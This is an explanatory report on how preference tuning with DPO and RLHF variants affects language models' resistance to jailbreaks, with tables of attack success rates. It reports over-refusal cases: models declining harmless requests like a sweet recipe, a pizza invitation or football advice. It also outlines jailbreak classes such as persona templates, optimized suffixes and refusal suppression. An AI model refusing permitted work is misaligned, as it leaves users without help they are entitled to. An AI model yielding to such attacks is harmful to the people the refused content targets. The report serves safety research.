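# Jailbreak robustness of language models after preference tuning on small datasets

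## Preference tuning, refusals and jailbreaks

Preference tuning trains a language model on comparisons. A person or another model looks at two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better. Training then makes responses like the better one more likely and responses like the worse one less likely. Developers use it to make chatbots helpful and to make them decline requests for help with crimes, weapons, harassment and the like. A jailbreak is a change to the prompt or its context meant to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Jailbreak robustness is how reliably a model still refuses despite such changes.

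Much of the public research on the subject uses small datasets of about a hundred to ten thousand labelled comparisons, while developers of well-known chatbots use far more. Tuning on a small dataset can strengthen refusals, weaken them or leave them unchanged, and the result depends a good deal on what the model has already learned.

### From raw text to a chatbot

Training begins with pretraining, in which a developer trains the model on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model can continue almost any text. As Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) note in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, much of the text usually comes from the internet, so the model may pick up its biases and toxicity. Pretraining does not reward refusals, so a pretrained model given a harmful question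 tends to produce a plausible continuation, which may well be an answer.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with example responses and trains the model to imitate them. For harmful prompts, the example response is typically a refusal. Preference tuning follows and adds a different signal, which *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes as "which answer a person likes better". Its data consists of preference pairs, each a prompt with one response labelled better (chosen) and one labelled worse (rejected). Unlike an SFT example, a preference pair shows the model what to avoid as well as what to do, which seems well suited to training refusals.

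In the pipelines open enough to check, refusals seem to be largely in place before preference tuning starts, which is a bit surprising. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published scores for a model after each of three stages: SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO, the most common way to train on preference pairs), then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The Allen Institute for AI, which also produced *Tülu 3*, did the same for several models in *Olmo 3* (2025). The safety scores below are averages over a set of tests, and higher is better.

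| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct, 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

(The "B" figures are billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. "Think" models write out their reasoning before they answer.)

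DPO changed the score by less than four points in all four rows and lowered it in two. The table shows that the stages after SFT added little, but it has no scores from before SFT, so it can't show how much SFT contributed. DPO's effect was small partly because the preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct didn't focus on refusals. Only about a tenth of the prompts (26,671 of 259,922) came from safety datasets. The developers also built many of the pairs by taking the chosen response from a large model and the rejected one from a small model, so the two responses differ more in general quality than in whether they refuse or comply. Pairs aimed at refusals could have a quite different effect.

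### The RLHF objective and the DPO loss

The older method of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lay out its usual steps before proposing their replacement. The developer samples pairs of responses from the SFT model and asks people which one they prefer. Those choices go into fitting a reward model, a second network that gives any response a score. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices: if two responses to a prompt have equal scores, people pick each half the time, and the larger the gap, the more reliably they pick the higher one. (A gap of 1.5 corresponds to about 82%.) Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to maximize

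$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here:

- $x$ is a prompt from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ is a response to it.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$.
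- $r_\phi(x, y)$ is the reward model's score, $\phi$ being the reward model's own weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts and sampled responses.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the SFT model.
- $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every response the same probability and grows as they part ways.
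- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the price of drifting from the reference model.

The objective is the reward minus β times the divergence. The divergence penalty is included because a reward model is only accurate on the sort of text people rated. Without the penalty, training can push the language model toward unusual text where high scores are meaningless, or collapse its output into a few high-scoring responses. For refusals, such a collapse could mean giving the same stock apology to every prompt.

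RLHF is a lot of machinery, since it needs a second network and repeated sampling of fresh responses. DPO gets rid of both with some algebra. For any given reward $r$, the objective above has a known best solution: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and divide by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

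$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi$ is that best solution. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so computing it is hopeless in practice. But the Bradley–Terry model only uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the language model and its frozen copy alone:

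$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(\beta m)\big]$$

The margin $m$ is the chosen response's gain in log-probability over the reference model, minus the rejected response's gain:

$$m = \big(\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big) - \big(\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner), $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser), and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training lowers the loss on $\mathcal{D}$, the set of preference pairs.

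In an example pair with β = 0.1, the log-probability before training is −20 for the chosen response and −18 for the rejected one, so the model is about seven times more likely to give the rejected one. After some training, the chosen response has risen to −15 and the rejected one has fallen to −28. Relative to the reference model, the chosen response has gained 5 and the rejected one has lost 10, so the margin between them is 15. The loss is −log σ(0.1 × 15) = −log σ(1.5) ≈ −log 0.82 ≈ 0.20, down from log 2 ≈ 0.69 at the start, when the margin was 0.

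Rafailov and colleagues also worked out that each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how badly the model still ranks the pair. They found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate. In the example, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.18, so the pair has less effect on the model as training proceeds. With a larger β, the loss gets close to zero at a smaller margin. At β = 0.5, the same margin of 15 would leave a loss of about 0.0006. This is roughly how β keeps the model close to its starting point.

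The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so training can reduce the loss while making both less likely, even when the preferred response is a refusal. The loss also covers only the prompts in the dataset. If the data teach a model to refuse a request in one wording, any protection against other wordings has to come from generalization.

### What a safety pair looks like

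In safety DPO, the prompt is a harmful request, the chosen response is safe and the rejected response is harmful. Typically, the chosen response is a refusal and the rejected one contains the harmful content (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026, *Addition by Subtraction*).

In a mild case, a café owner might ask for a glowing review of the café, written as if by a customer. The chosen response declines to invent a customer and offers to draft a note inviting real customers to leave reviews. The rejected response is the fake review, which describes a made-up anniversary dinner. Both are fluent and polite, and ordinary quality ratings might favour the fake review because it does what the owner asked, so training relies on the preference label to mark compliance as the fault.

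That prompt is a plain harmful request because it asks for a fake review outright. A jailbreak version still asks for the fake review but is written to get past the refusal. Most chatbot prompts, such as requests for a soup recipe or help with a broken spreadsheet formula, resemble neither, and safety training should not change the responses to them. The harder cases are harmless requests that look harmful. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko give the example "How to kill a Python program", where Python is a programming language and killing a program means stopping it.

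*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a dataset that deliberately covers all four combinations of harmful or benign requests with plain or adversarial phrasing. People often overlook benign requests with jailbreak-style phrasing, which are included so that a model doesn't learn to refuse the phrasing itself. The later SFT data for Olmo 3 Instruct include 49,965 prompts from WildJailbreak.

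### The main classes of jailbreak

Role-play and template attacks place the request inside a ready-made text, often one that assigns the model a persona with no scruples. Optimized-suffix attacks append a string of tokens that an algorithm found by trial and error, usually with access to the model's weights. In rewriting attacks, a second language model rephrases the request repeatedly until the target model complies. Forced response openings make the reply begin with words of agreement. Attackers do this through the prompt or, if they run the model themselves, by writing the words directly into the response.

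These older classes of attack persist. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) includes all four in its catalogue of attacks, and *TERM* (2026), a defence paper from November, still tests against persona templates and optimized suffixes from 2023 and 2024.

Robustness to one class of attack is weak evidence of robustness to another. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues tested 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences in *HarmBench* (2024), and found no attack that worked well on every model and no model that resisted every attack well. They also trained a model against optimized suffixes, which then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the more robust models of the time. The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike the one used in training, including those in which another model rewrites the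 prompt. The unevenness persists in newer models. When Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested Qwen-3-4B without any added defence, role-play succeeded on 52% of harmful requests, and a template that presents evidence in favour of complying succeeded on 94%.

Peláez-González and colleagues acknowledge that it is not well understood why rewording a request can defeat a refusal. They offer three explanations, two of which go back to work from 2023. The first is competing objectives, where training also rewards helpfulness and some prompts lead the model to favor it over refusal. The second is mismatched generalization, where pretraining covers far more kinds of text than any safety dataset, so the model has the knowledge to answer some requests it never learned to refuse. The third is thin coverage, where the safety data include the right kind of request but too few examples of it for the refusal to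 withstand small perturbations.

A thousand preference pairs can cover only a small fraction of the ways to phrase a request. If robustness depended only on coverage, preference tuning on such a small dataset should barely help against attacks outside its training data. Whether it does help has to be tested empirically.

### Attack success, refusal and over-refusal

Three numbers do most of the work in this literature.

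The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked harmful requests that yield a harmful completion, meaning a response that gives usable help with the request. Lower is better. Mazeika and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the attacked prompts, $f_T(x_i)$ is the first $T$ tokens of the model's response, $y$ is now the harmful behaviour the attacker is after, and $c$ is a judge that returns 1 if the response exhibits the behaviour and 0 if not. The judge may be a language model, a trained classifier or a keyword rule, and all of these make mistakes. Papers often also give an ASR for plain harmful requests, with no attack applied. That figure is generally the lower of the two, as Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) observe in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, so a model can look nearly perfect on plain requests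 and still fail badly under attack.

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. Even on the same prompts, the refusal rate and the attack success rate (ASR) can add up to less than 100%, because a response that rambles, misreads the question or gives useless advice is neither a refusal nor a harmful completion.

Over-refusal is declining a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. It needs its own set of test prompts, all of them harmless. The reason to bother is easiest to see with some invented models:

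| Invented model | ASR (lower is better) | Refusal rate (higher is better) | Over-refusal (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Answers everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Usually tells the difference | 6% | 92% | 5% |

The model that refuses everything gets perfect scores in the first two columns, but nobody would want to use it. A training method that only makes a model refuse more readily moves its scores towards the top row, which would look like progress without the last column.

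Defences that lower the attack success rate (ASR) can also raise over-refusal, by very different amounts. Guan and colleagues applied safety DPO to three models and, on average, cut the ASR of a persona template from 41.1% to 2.7%, while over-refusal rose from 20.5% to 27.7%. Most people would probably accept that trade-off. It was worse for Deep Refusal, one of the rival defences that Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which lowered the average ASR over ten prompt-level attacks from 48% to 22% but raised over-refusal from 5% to 48%. Their own method, which uses DPO, lowered ASR to 18% with over-refusal at only 1%. Part of that advantage may come from its training data, which included 150 harmless prompts from the same benchmark that supplied the 100 test prompts.

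### What counts as a modest data budget

A data budget is the number of labelled preference pairs or examples used for alignment. A modest budget is roughly a hundred to ten thousand pairs.

Most people working at this scale adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*. Pretraining a large model costs tens of millions of dollars in computing, and good models are available for free, so organizations commonly start from a released model that they want to make safer for a particular use. The paper's training runs used about 2,000 pairs and cost $3 for an 8-billion-parameter model and $20 for a 72-billion-parameter one. Academic groups testing new methods use similar amounts of data. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko used 1,000 safety pairs, plus 1,000 ordinary and harmless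 examples to preserve general ability. Guan and colleagues varied the number of pairs, starting from 100.

Full pipelines use far more data. Olmo 3 Instruct used 2,152,112 prompts for SFT, then 259,922 for DPO. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes an Arabic–English pipeline with about 2.94 million instruction examples and 195,000 preference pairs. The researchers curated 5,400 of those pairs themselves, less than 3%. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues describe the preference datasets behind current leading open models as "often in the millions".

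The raw totals exaggerate the gap somewhat, because most of the data in a large pipeline is about mathematics, code, conversation and other topics besides safety. If only safety prompts count, 10,000 pairs is more than a third of what went into the DPO stage of Olmo 3 Instruct. However, all three groups ran their small-budget experiments on released models that had already been through safety training. Their few thousand pairs add to existing refusal behavior, so the results don't show how much data it would take to make a raw pretrained model safe.

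More preference data does not always help. Olmo 3's developers found that scores on two of their benchmarks, one for chat and one for logic puzzles, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs and then stalled or dropped, so they treated dataset size as a setting to tune. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, for general preference tuning, DPO does best with only 5,000 to 10,000 examples. In early 2025, they were unsure whether the same holds for safety under jailbreaks, or whether even fewer examples would be enough.

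## Safety data in RLHF, from Llama 2 onwards

While developing Llama 2-Chat, Meta measured how adding safety data changes a chatbot (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). The team trained six versions of the model on the same 900,000 or so helpfulness examples, adding 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a set of about 100,000 safety examples. The 1% and 10% versions therefore had fairly small safety sets, of about 1,000 and 10,000 examples, alongside the much larger helpfulness set. The team then scored each version's responses with two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness.

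The average safety score rose markedly with the share of safety data, and the worst-scoring responses gradually disappeared. Average helpfulness stayed flat. The team guessed that 900,000 helpfulness examples were already plenty.

One sample prompt in the Llama 2 paper asks for "spicy" insults for a comedy roast. With 1% and 10% of the safety data, the model wrote insults, which scored 0.05 and 0.18 out of 1 for safety. With 25%, it declined to be rude and offered gentler jokes, which scored 0.91. With 50%, it refused outright. On this prompt, the model stopped writing insults between 10,000 and 25,000 safety examples, but a single hand-picked prompt can't locate a general threshold.

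Adding safety data also increased false refusals, Meta's term for over-refusal. The increase was negligible on the ordinary helpfulness prompts, from 0.006% (one response) to 0.05% (eight responses), but on 210 harmless prompts that Meta chose because they look harmful, the rate rose from 15% to 27%. An average over thousands of ordinary prompts would not show this larger increase. The model refused to give a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas crack". With all of the safety data, it also turned down an invitation to get pizza, apparently because the prompt called pineapple on pizza an abomination. The helpfulness score for that prompt fell from 0.81 with 50% of the safety data to 0.04 with 100%.

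The experiment is weaker evidence about jailbreaks than it looks, because Meta scored the six versions with its own reward models and didn't report an attack success rate (ASR) for them. It is also unclear how much the experiment shows about RLHF. Touvron and colleagues describe it as varying the data in the RLHF stage, but they trained the six versions with their supervised recipe, starting from the pretrained model and running for two epochs (passes through the data).

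### Fresh responses and imperfect reward models

Models may learn safety differently under RLHF than under DPO, because the reward model in RLHF scores responses generated during training, while standard DPO uses a fixed set of response pairs. If the model starts giving harmful help in a new way partway through training, RLHF can penalize it, but the fixed pairs may contain no similar example. The RL stage also needs only prompts, since the model generates the responses.

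However, the model learns whatever the reward model rewards. Meta's safety reward model agreed with human raters on 64.5% of the pairs in Meta's safety test set. Agreement was 94.3% where raters found one response significantly better, but 55.3%, close to chance, where they saw almost no difference. During reinforcement learning, Touvron and colleagues used the safety score for prompts they had tagged as risky and for any response whose safety score fell below 0.15. Otherwise they used the helpfulness score. On the test set, 89% of the responses below that threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. An unsafe response that scored above the threshold on an untagged prompt would be rewarded only for helpfulness.

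Reward models also become less accurate as the language model changes, because they were trained on people's comparisons of responses from earlier versions. Meta dealt with this by collecting new comparisons every week from its latest models, which a small project can rarely do.

The choice of prompts matters as well. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, first tried reinforcement learning on harmful prompts only, with a reward for safe responses. The reward quickly reached its maximum, responses became short, and the model ended up declining to explain how to shoot a goal in football. Refusing everything is a perfectly good strategy if no prompt in training penalizes it. Adding harmless prompts, with a separate reward for helpfulness, largely fixed the problem. (Leaving safety prompts out isn't safe either, since reinforcement learning on something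 unrelated, such as mathematics, may erode refusals.)

Many current reinforcement learning methods, including group relative policy optimization (GRPO), sample several responses to a prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. A harmful prompt is therefore useless for training if all the responses are equally safe or equally unsafe. For this reason, Alibaba's Qwen team, in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt in WildJailbreak and dropped the prompts where all eight were safe or all eight unsafe. That left about 13,700 prompts for the model's reasoning mode and 6,700 for its ordinary mode. The number of usable prompts thus depends on the model and shrinks as the model becomes safer.

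### A reward for help and a cost for harm

Meta's threshold of 0.15 was a rough way to combine two scores that often pull in opposite directions. The café owner's fake review deserves a high score for helpfulness and a low one for safety, and a single number has to blur the two. Safe RLHF, a method that researchers at Peking University introduced in 2023, keeps them apart. People judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the developer fits a reward model $r_\phi$ to the first set of judgements and a cost model $c_\psi$ to the second. Training then solves a constrained problem:

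$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c_\psi(x,y)\big] \le 0$$

A positive cost means that a response is harmful, and a negative cost means that it is safe. In practice, the algorithm maximizes the reward minus λ times the cost, and it adjusts λ as it goes. When the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm becomes more expensive. When the average is below the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. The developer therefore doesn't have to guess the right exchange rate between help and harm in advance. (SafeDPO later adapted this idea to training directly on pairs.)

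Safe RLHF constrains the average cost of a model's responses, so a model can satisfy the constraint and still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. Suppose 98 responses have a cost of −1 and two are extremely harmful, with a cost of 20 each. The average is −0.58, which satisfies the constraint, but an attacker could still exploit the two harmful responses. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) presents variants that give extra weight to the highest costs. On HarmBench prompts, which were not used in training, a GPT-4o-mini judge preferred the responses of five such variants to those of Safe RLHF more often than the reverse. These comparisons don't measure how often any of the models complied with the harmful requests.

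*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports results on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public jailbreak test set. A model trained with Safe RLHF gave unsafe responses to 86 prompts (43%), while a new variant that uses a fixed penalty for breaking the constraint did so for 17 (8.5%). The variant's developers ran the comparison, so it may overstate the gap. Still, 43% is high for a method designed around safety, and it suggests that separating reward from cost isn't enough if the cost model or the penalty is poor.

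### Why a reference model may preserve harmful responses

Both RLHF and DPO penalize the model for drifting from the reference model, and this penalty may be another weakness. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) argue in *Mission Impossible* that the penalty helps keep harmful responses available to attackers.

They split a prompt into a concept (what it is about) and a query (how it is put), and they make three main assumptions:

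- The concept alone determines which responses are possible. The query only changes how likely each one is, and an attacker can change the query but not the concept.
- After preference tuning, the model still gives meaningful responses, and the harmful ones it learned in pretraining are still among the possibilities.
- By rewording the query, an attacker can shift the model's probabilities toward harm by up to some distance ε.

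They count a model as jailbroken on a concept if its harmful responses have a total probability of at least $p$. The threshold can be small, because an attacker who can try again needs only about $1/p$ attempts. Under these assumptions, the probability that training produces a model the attacker can jailbreak is at least

$$1 - \gamma_s\big(1 - \Phi(a_\epsilon)\big), \qquad a_\epsilon = \frac{|E_h| - 1 - (n-1)p}{\sqrt{(n-1)\,p\,(1-p)}} + \sqrt{n-1}\;\epsilon$$

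Here $n$ is the number of possible responses, $|E_h|$ is the number of harmful ones, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The factor $\gamma_s$ measures how tightly training concentrates models in the region too safe for the attacker to overcome, compared with an even spread over all possible behaviours.

With 1,001 possible responses, 500 of them harmful, and a threshold of 1%, the first term of $a_\epsilon$ is about 155. Φ is then practically 1, and a jailbreak looks certain. But if training reliably produces models in the safe region, $\gamma_s$ is extremely large, and the bound falls to zero or below and becomes uninformative. So the theorem, which Su and colleagues titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable", depends on training being unable to concentrate models that tightly in the safe region.

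The best solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and renormalizes them. This factor is never zero, so a harmful response that the reference model might give keeps some probability after training. How much it keeps depends strongly on β, the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose there are only two possible responses, one safe and one harmful, which start out equally likely. If the safe one has a reward higher by 1, the harmful one keeps a probability of about 12% at β = 0.5, but only about 0.005% at β = 0.1.

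Their remedy, E-RLHF, changes one term of the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x_s)\big]$$

For a harmful prompt $x$, the reference model now receives $x_s$, which is $x$ with a sentence in front that asks for an ethical response. The model in training still receives $x$, so it stays close to what the reference model would do after a safety reminder. Harmless prompts are unchanged. The same substitution works in the DPO loss, and Su and colleagues tested that version, called E-DPO. They started from a public SFT model and a public preference dataset, and used GPT-3.5-Turbo to pick out the harmful prompts. The table gives the average ASR over plain requests and ten kinds of attack. For AdvBench, an older collection of harmful requests, they used the first 100.

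| Model | HarmBench ASR | AdvBench ASR |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.47% | 40.09% |
| DPO | 42.00% | 28.40% |
| E-DPO | 36.95% | 20.89% |

E-DPO did at least as well as ordinary DPO on every attack and needed no extra training compute, while its score on a general test of chat quality fell only slightly, from 6.8 to 6.6 out of 10. The gain depends on the wording of the reminder. Su and colleagues tried four versions, and these results are for the best one. With the weakest, the average attack success rate on HarmBench was 41.90%, almost the same as with DPO, and the model did slightly worse than DPO on AdvBench. Adding the best reminder to harmless prompts as well as harmful ones raised the HarmBench average to 43.27%, which fits their view that the reference model should change only for harmful requests. More than a third of the HarmBench attempts still succeeded against the best model. E-DPO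 seems worth using, but these results don't show that the reference model is the main reason jailbreaks work.

### Reinforcement learning and DPO under the same jailbreaks

In April 2025, Peláez-González and colleagues considered it unclear whether DPO or reinforcement learning makes models safer. Matched comparisons are still rare, and the two most informative ones have opposite results.

The closest match is the study by Kim and colleagues. They took Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small released model, and briefly trained it to reason about harmful requests before answering. They then compared reinforcement learning (GRPO) with a version of DPO that adds an SFT term, each starting from this model. Both methods used the same 2,000 prompts, the same reward and a similar amount of computation. For DPO, they ranked eight responses per prompt and formed four pairs, about 8,000 in all, so the comparison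 is modest in scale. They repeated it with five prompt mixtures, from 10% to 90% harmful, and attacked the trained models on 400 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, using an optimized suffix, evolved persona templates, automatic rewriting and persuasion.

Reinforcement learning with reasoning gave the best balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless prompts. Raising the share of harmful prompts in the training data made these models safer but also increased over-refusal, while the DPO and SFT models changed little. Kim and colleagues think a model learns to adapt to the prompt better by exploring new responses than by training on fixed examples. That is plausible, but the training settings weren't matched. The learning rate was 300 times higher for DPO than for reinforcement learning, so a badly tuned DPO run could produce the same result. The study also tested only one small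 model.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which DPO did better than GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B was trained against a second model that learned to disguise harmful requests and make harmless ones look suspicious. The DPO was online, meaning that the model wrote new responses during training and a judge model picked the better of each pair. In the GRPO version, the judge scored each response separately. The table shows the ASR on three fixed sets of jailbreak prompts.

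| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Persona templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| GRPO, responses scored singly | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Online DPO, responses compared | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Online DPO, responses scored singly | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Online DPO, compared, no weight averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Over-refusal doesn't explain the gap, since the main DPO model refused 5.6% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts and the GRPO model 6.4%. The way the judge scored responses might explain some of it. When Paulus and colleagues had the judge score each response separately for DPO, as it did for GRPO, nearly all of DPO's advantage on HarmBench vanished, and DPO became worse than GRPO on WildJailbreak. Weight averaging mattered even more. The main DPO run generated responses with a smoothed average of the model's recent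 weights. When the latest weights were used instead, DPO did worse than GRPO on two of the three sets. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that better settings or a better reward might improve GRPO.

The two results are easier to reconcile if the choice of algorithm matters less than where the responses come from and how well the judge ranks them. In both experiments, the winning method learned from responses that the model wrote during training. Most small projects instead use standard DPO on a few thousand fixed pairs. Only Kim and colleagues compared something close to this with reinforcement learning, and the mismatch in learning rates makes their result hard to rely on.

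## Safety DPO with 100 to 63,094 preference pairs

In September 2026, Guan and colleagues measured how more data and cleaner data affect standard DPO on fixed pairs. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 100 to 63,094 preference pairs and tested each copy with the same jailbreak.

The pairs come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset from Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024). Language models wrote most of the prompts, one category of harm at a time, and three Llama-based models answered them. Annotators, working with an AI system, labelled each response as safe or unsafe and compared the responses in each pair. The safer response in a pair is often still harmful. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) ran a judge over 43,452 of the pairs, and it rated 82.2% of the chosen responses unsafe.

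Guan and colleagues therefore compared the original set of 63,094 pairs with a filtered subset of 5,406, in which each pair has one response labelled safe and one labelled unsafe.

The jailbreak was refusal suppression, a fixed template with instructions to avoid the wording of a refusal. A language model classified each response by whether it gave usable help, and its classifications matched a human reviewer's on 98.6% of a sample. Before training, the attack succeeded on 34.9% of about 313 harmful requests.

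| Preference pairs | Weight updates (approximate) | ASR, original pairs | ASR, filtered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 200 | 2 | 34.7% | 33.5% |
| 500 | 4 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 16 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 | 39 | 25.0% | – |
| 5,406 (all filtered pairs) | 42 | – | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 78 | 19.8% | – |
| 20,000 | 156 | 16.3% | – |
| 40,000 | 313 | 12.2% | – |
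| 63,094 (all original pairs) | 490 | 9.9% | – |

The ASR fell slowly with the original pairs and was still falling at the largest dataset size, but it fell much faster with the filtered pairs. About 2,000 filtered pairs did as well as 40,000 original ones, and only one attack succeeded after training on the full filtered set.

Small differences in the table mean little. The figures for 100 and 200 pairs are averages over three training runs, but all the others come from one run each, and one response accounts for 0.3 points. The results for 2,000 and 5,000 original pairs differ by only about four responses.

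Ji and colleagues built the prompts around kinds of harm, not jailbreak templates, so the model must have generalized from the requests it trained on to similar requests inside a template. That is encouraging, but Guan and colleagues used one fixed template and did not test attackers who adjust their prompts to the model. The 0.3% result is weak evidence of how the model would respond to such attackers.

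### Fewer pairs also meant fewer updates

Each training update adjusts the model's weights once, using one batch of preference pairs. Guan and colleagues used batches of 256 pairs and two passes through the data at every dataset size, so larger datasets produced more updates. With 100 pairs, the whole dataset fits in one batch, so the model gets only two small updates, both on the same pairs. With 63,094 pairs, it gets about 490 updates.

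After training on 100 pairs, the ASR was within about a point of the untuned model's 34.9%. But this training took only two steps, which would probably have changed the ASR little whatever the pairs contained, so the result is very weak evidence that 100 pairs are too few.

Comparisons within each column have the same problem. From 100 to 5,406 filtered pairs, the data grew 54-fold and the updates about 21-fold, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the curve as practical scaling under a fixed recipe, not as the effect of data quantity at constant compute. A developer who plans to use that recipe can use the curve directly, but it doesn't show more generally how much a model can learn from a few hundred pairs.

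A cleaner experiment would repeat the small datasets until every run had the same number of updates. Too much repetition may make the model memorize the responses, but there is indirect evidence that small datasets can lower the ASR more than the table suggests. Guan and colleagues also tested flow steering, which leaves the model's weights alone and trains a small separate network to shift its internal activations away from those of unsafe responses. With 200 filtered pairs, flow steering lowered the ASR to 27.4%, while DPO lowered it only to 33.5%. The steering network made ten passes through the data in batches of four to eight, or at least 250 updates. The two methods are too different for a strict comparison, but the 200 pairs clearly contained useful information that DPO had not used. With all 5,406 filtered pairs, DPO did better, lowering the ASR to 0.3%, compared with 25.6% for flow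 steering.

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) restored refusals in models that had lost some of them in later fine-tuning. They used SFT to train for ten passes on a single harmful request answered with a refusal. Restoring a behaviour is presumably easier than teaching it, and an optimization procedure chose the example from 256 candidates, so a random one might do worse. Still, one example can support ten updates, more than Guan and colleagues' recipe gives to 1,000 pairs.

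More updates don't guarantee a robust model. Kumar and colleagues used the same β, learning rate and adapter rank as Guan and colleagues. An adapter is a small set of added weights that a developer trains instead of the full model. But they made five passes over about 7,400 clean pairs in batches of 32, or about 1,150 updates. After standard DPO, LLaMA-3-8B still had an ASR of 23.6% against optimized suffixes and 41.6% against forced response openings.

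Kumar and colleagues started with models deliberately stripped of their built-in refusals. Before training, the same two attacks succeeded against these models 67.6% and 88.2% of the time. They also trained adapters on fewer parts of the model, and their attacks are probably harder to resist than a fixed template. With so many differences, comparing the two studies can't show how much the extra updates helped. It does suggest that the 0.3% in the table is partly due to the refusals Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct already had.

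### Why 5,406 filtered pairs beat 63,094 unfiltered ones

Although the number of pairs and the number of updates are confounded, neither can explain the gap between the two columns. Training on the full original set used nearly 12 times as many pairs and updates as training on the filtered set, so if either were the main factor, the model trained on the original set should have been more robust. Its ASR was 9.9%, against 0.3% for the model trained on the filtered set.

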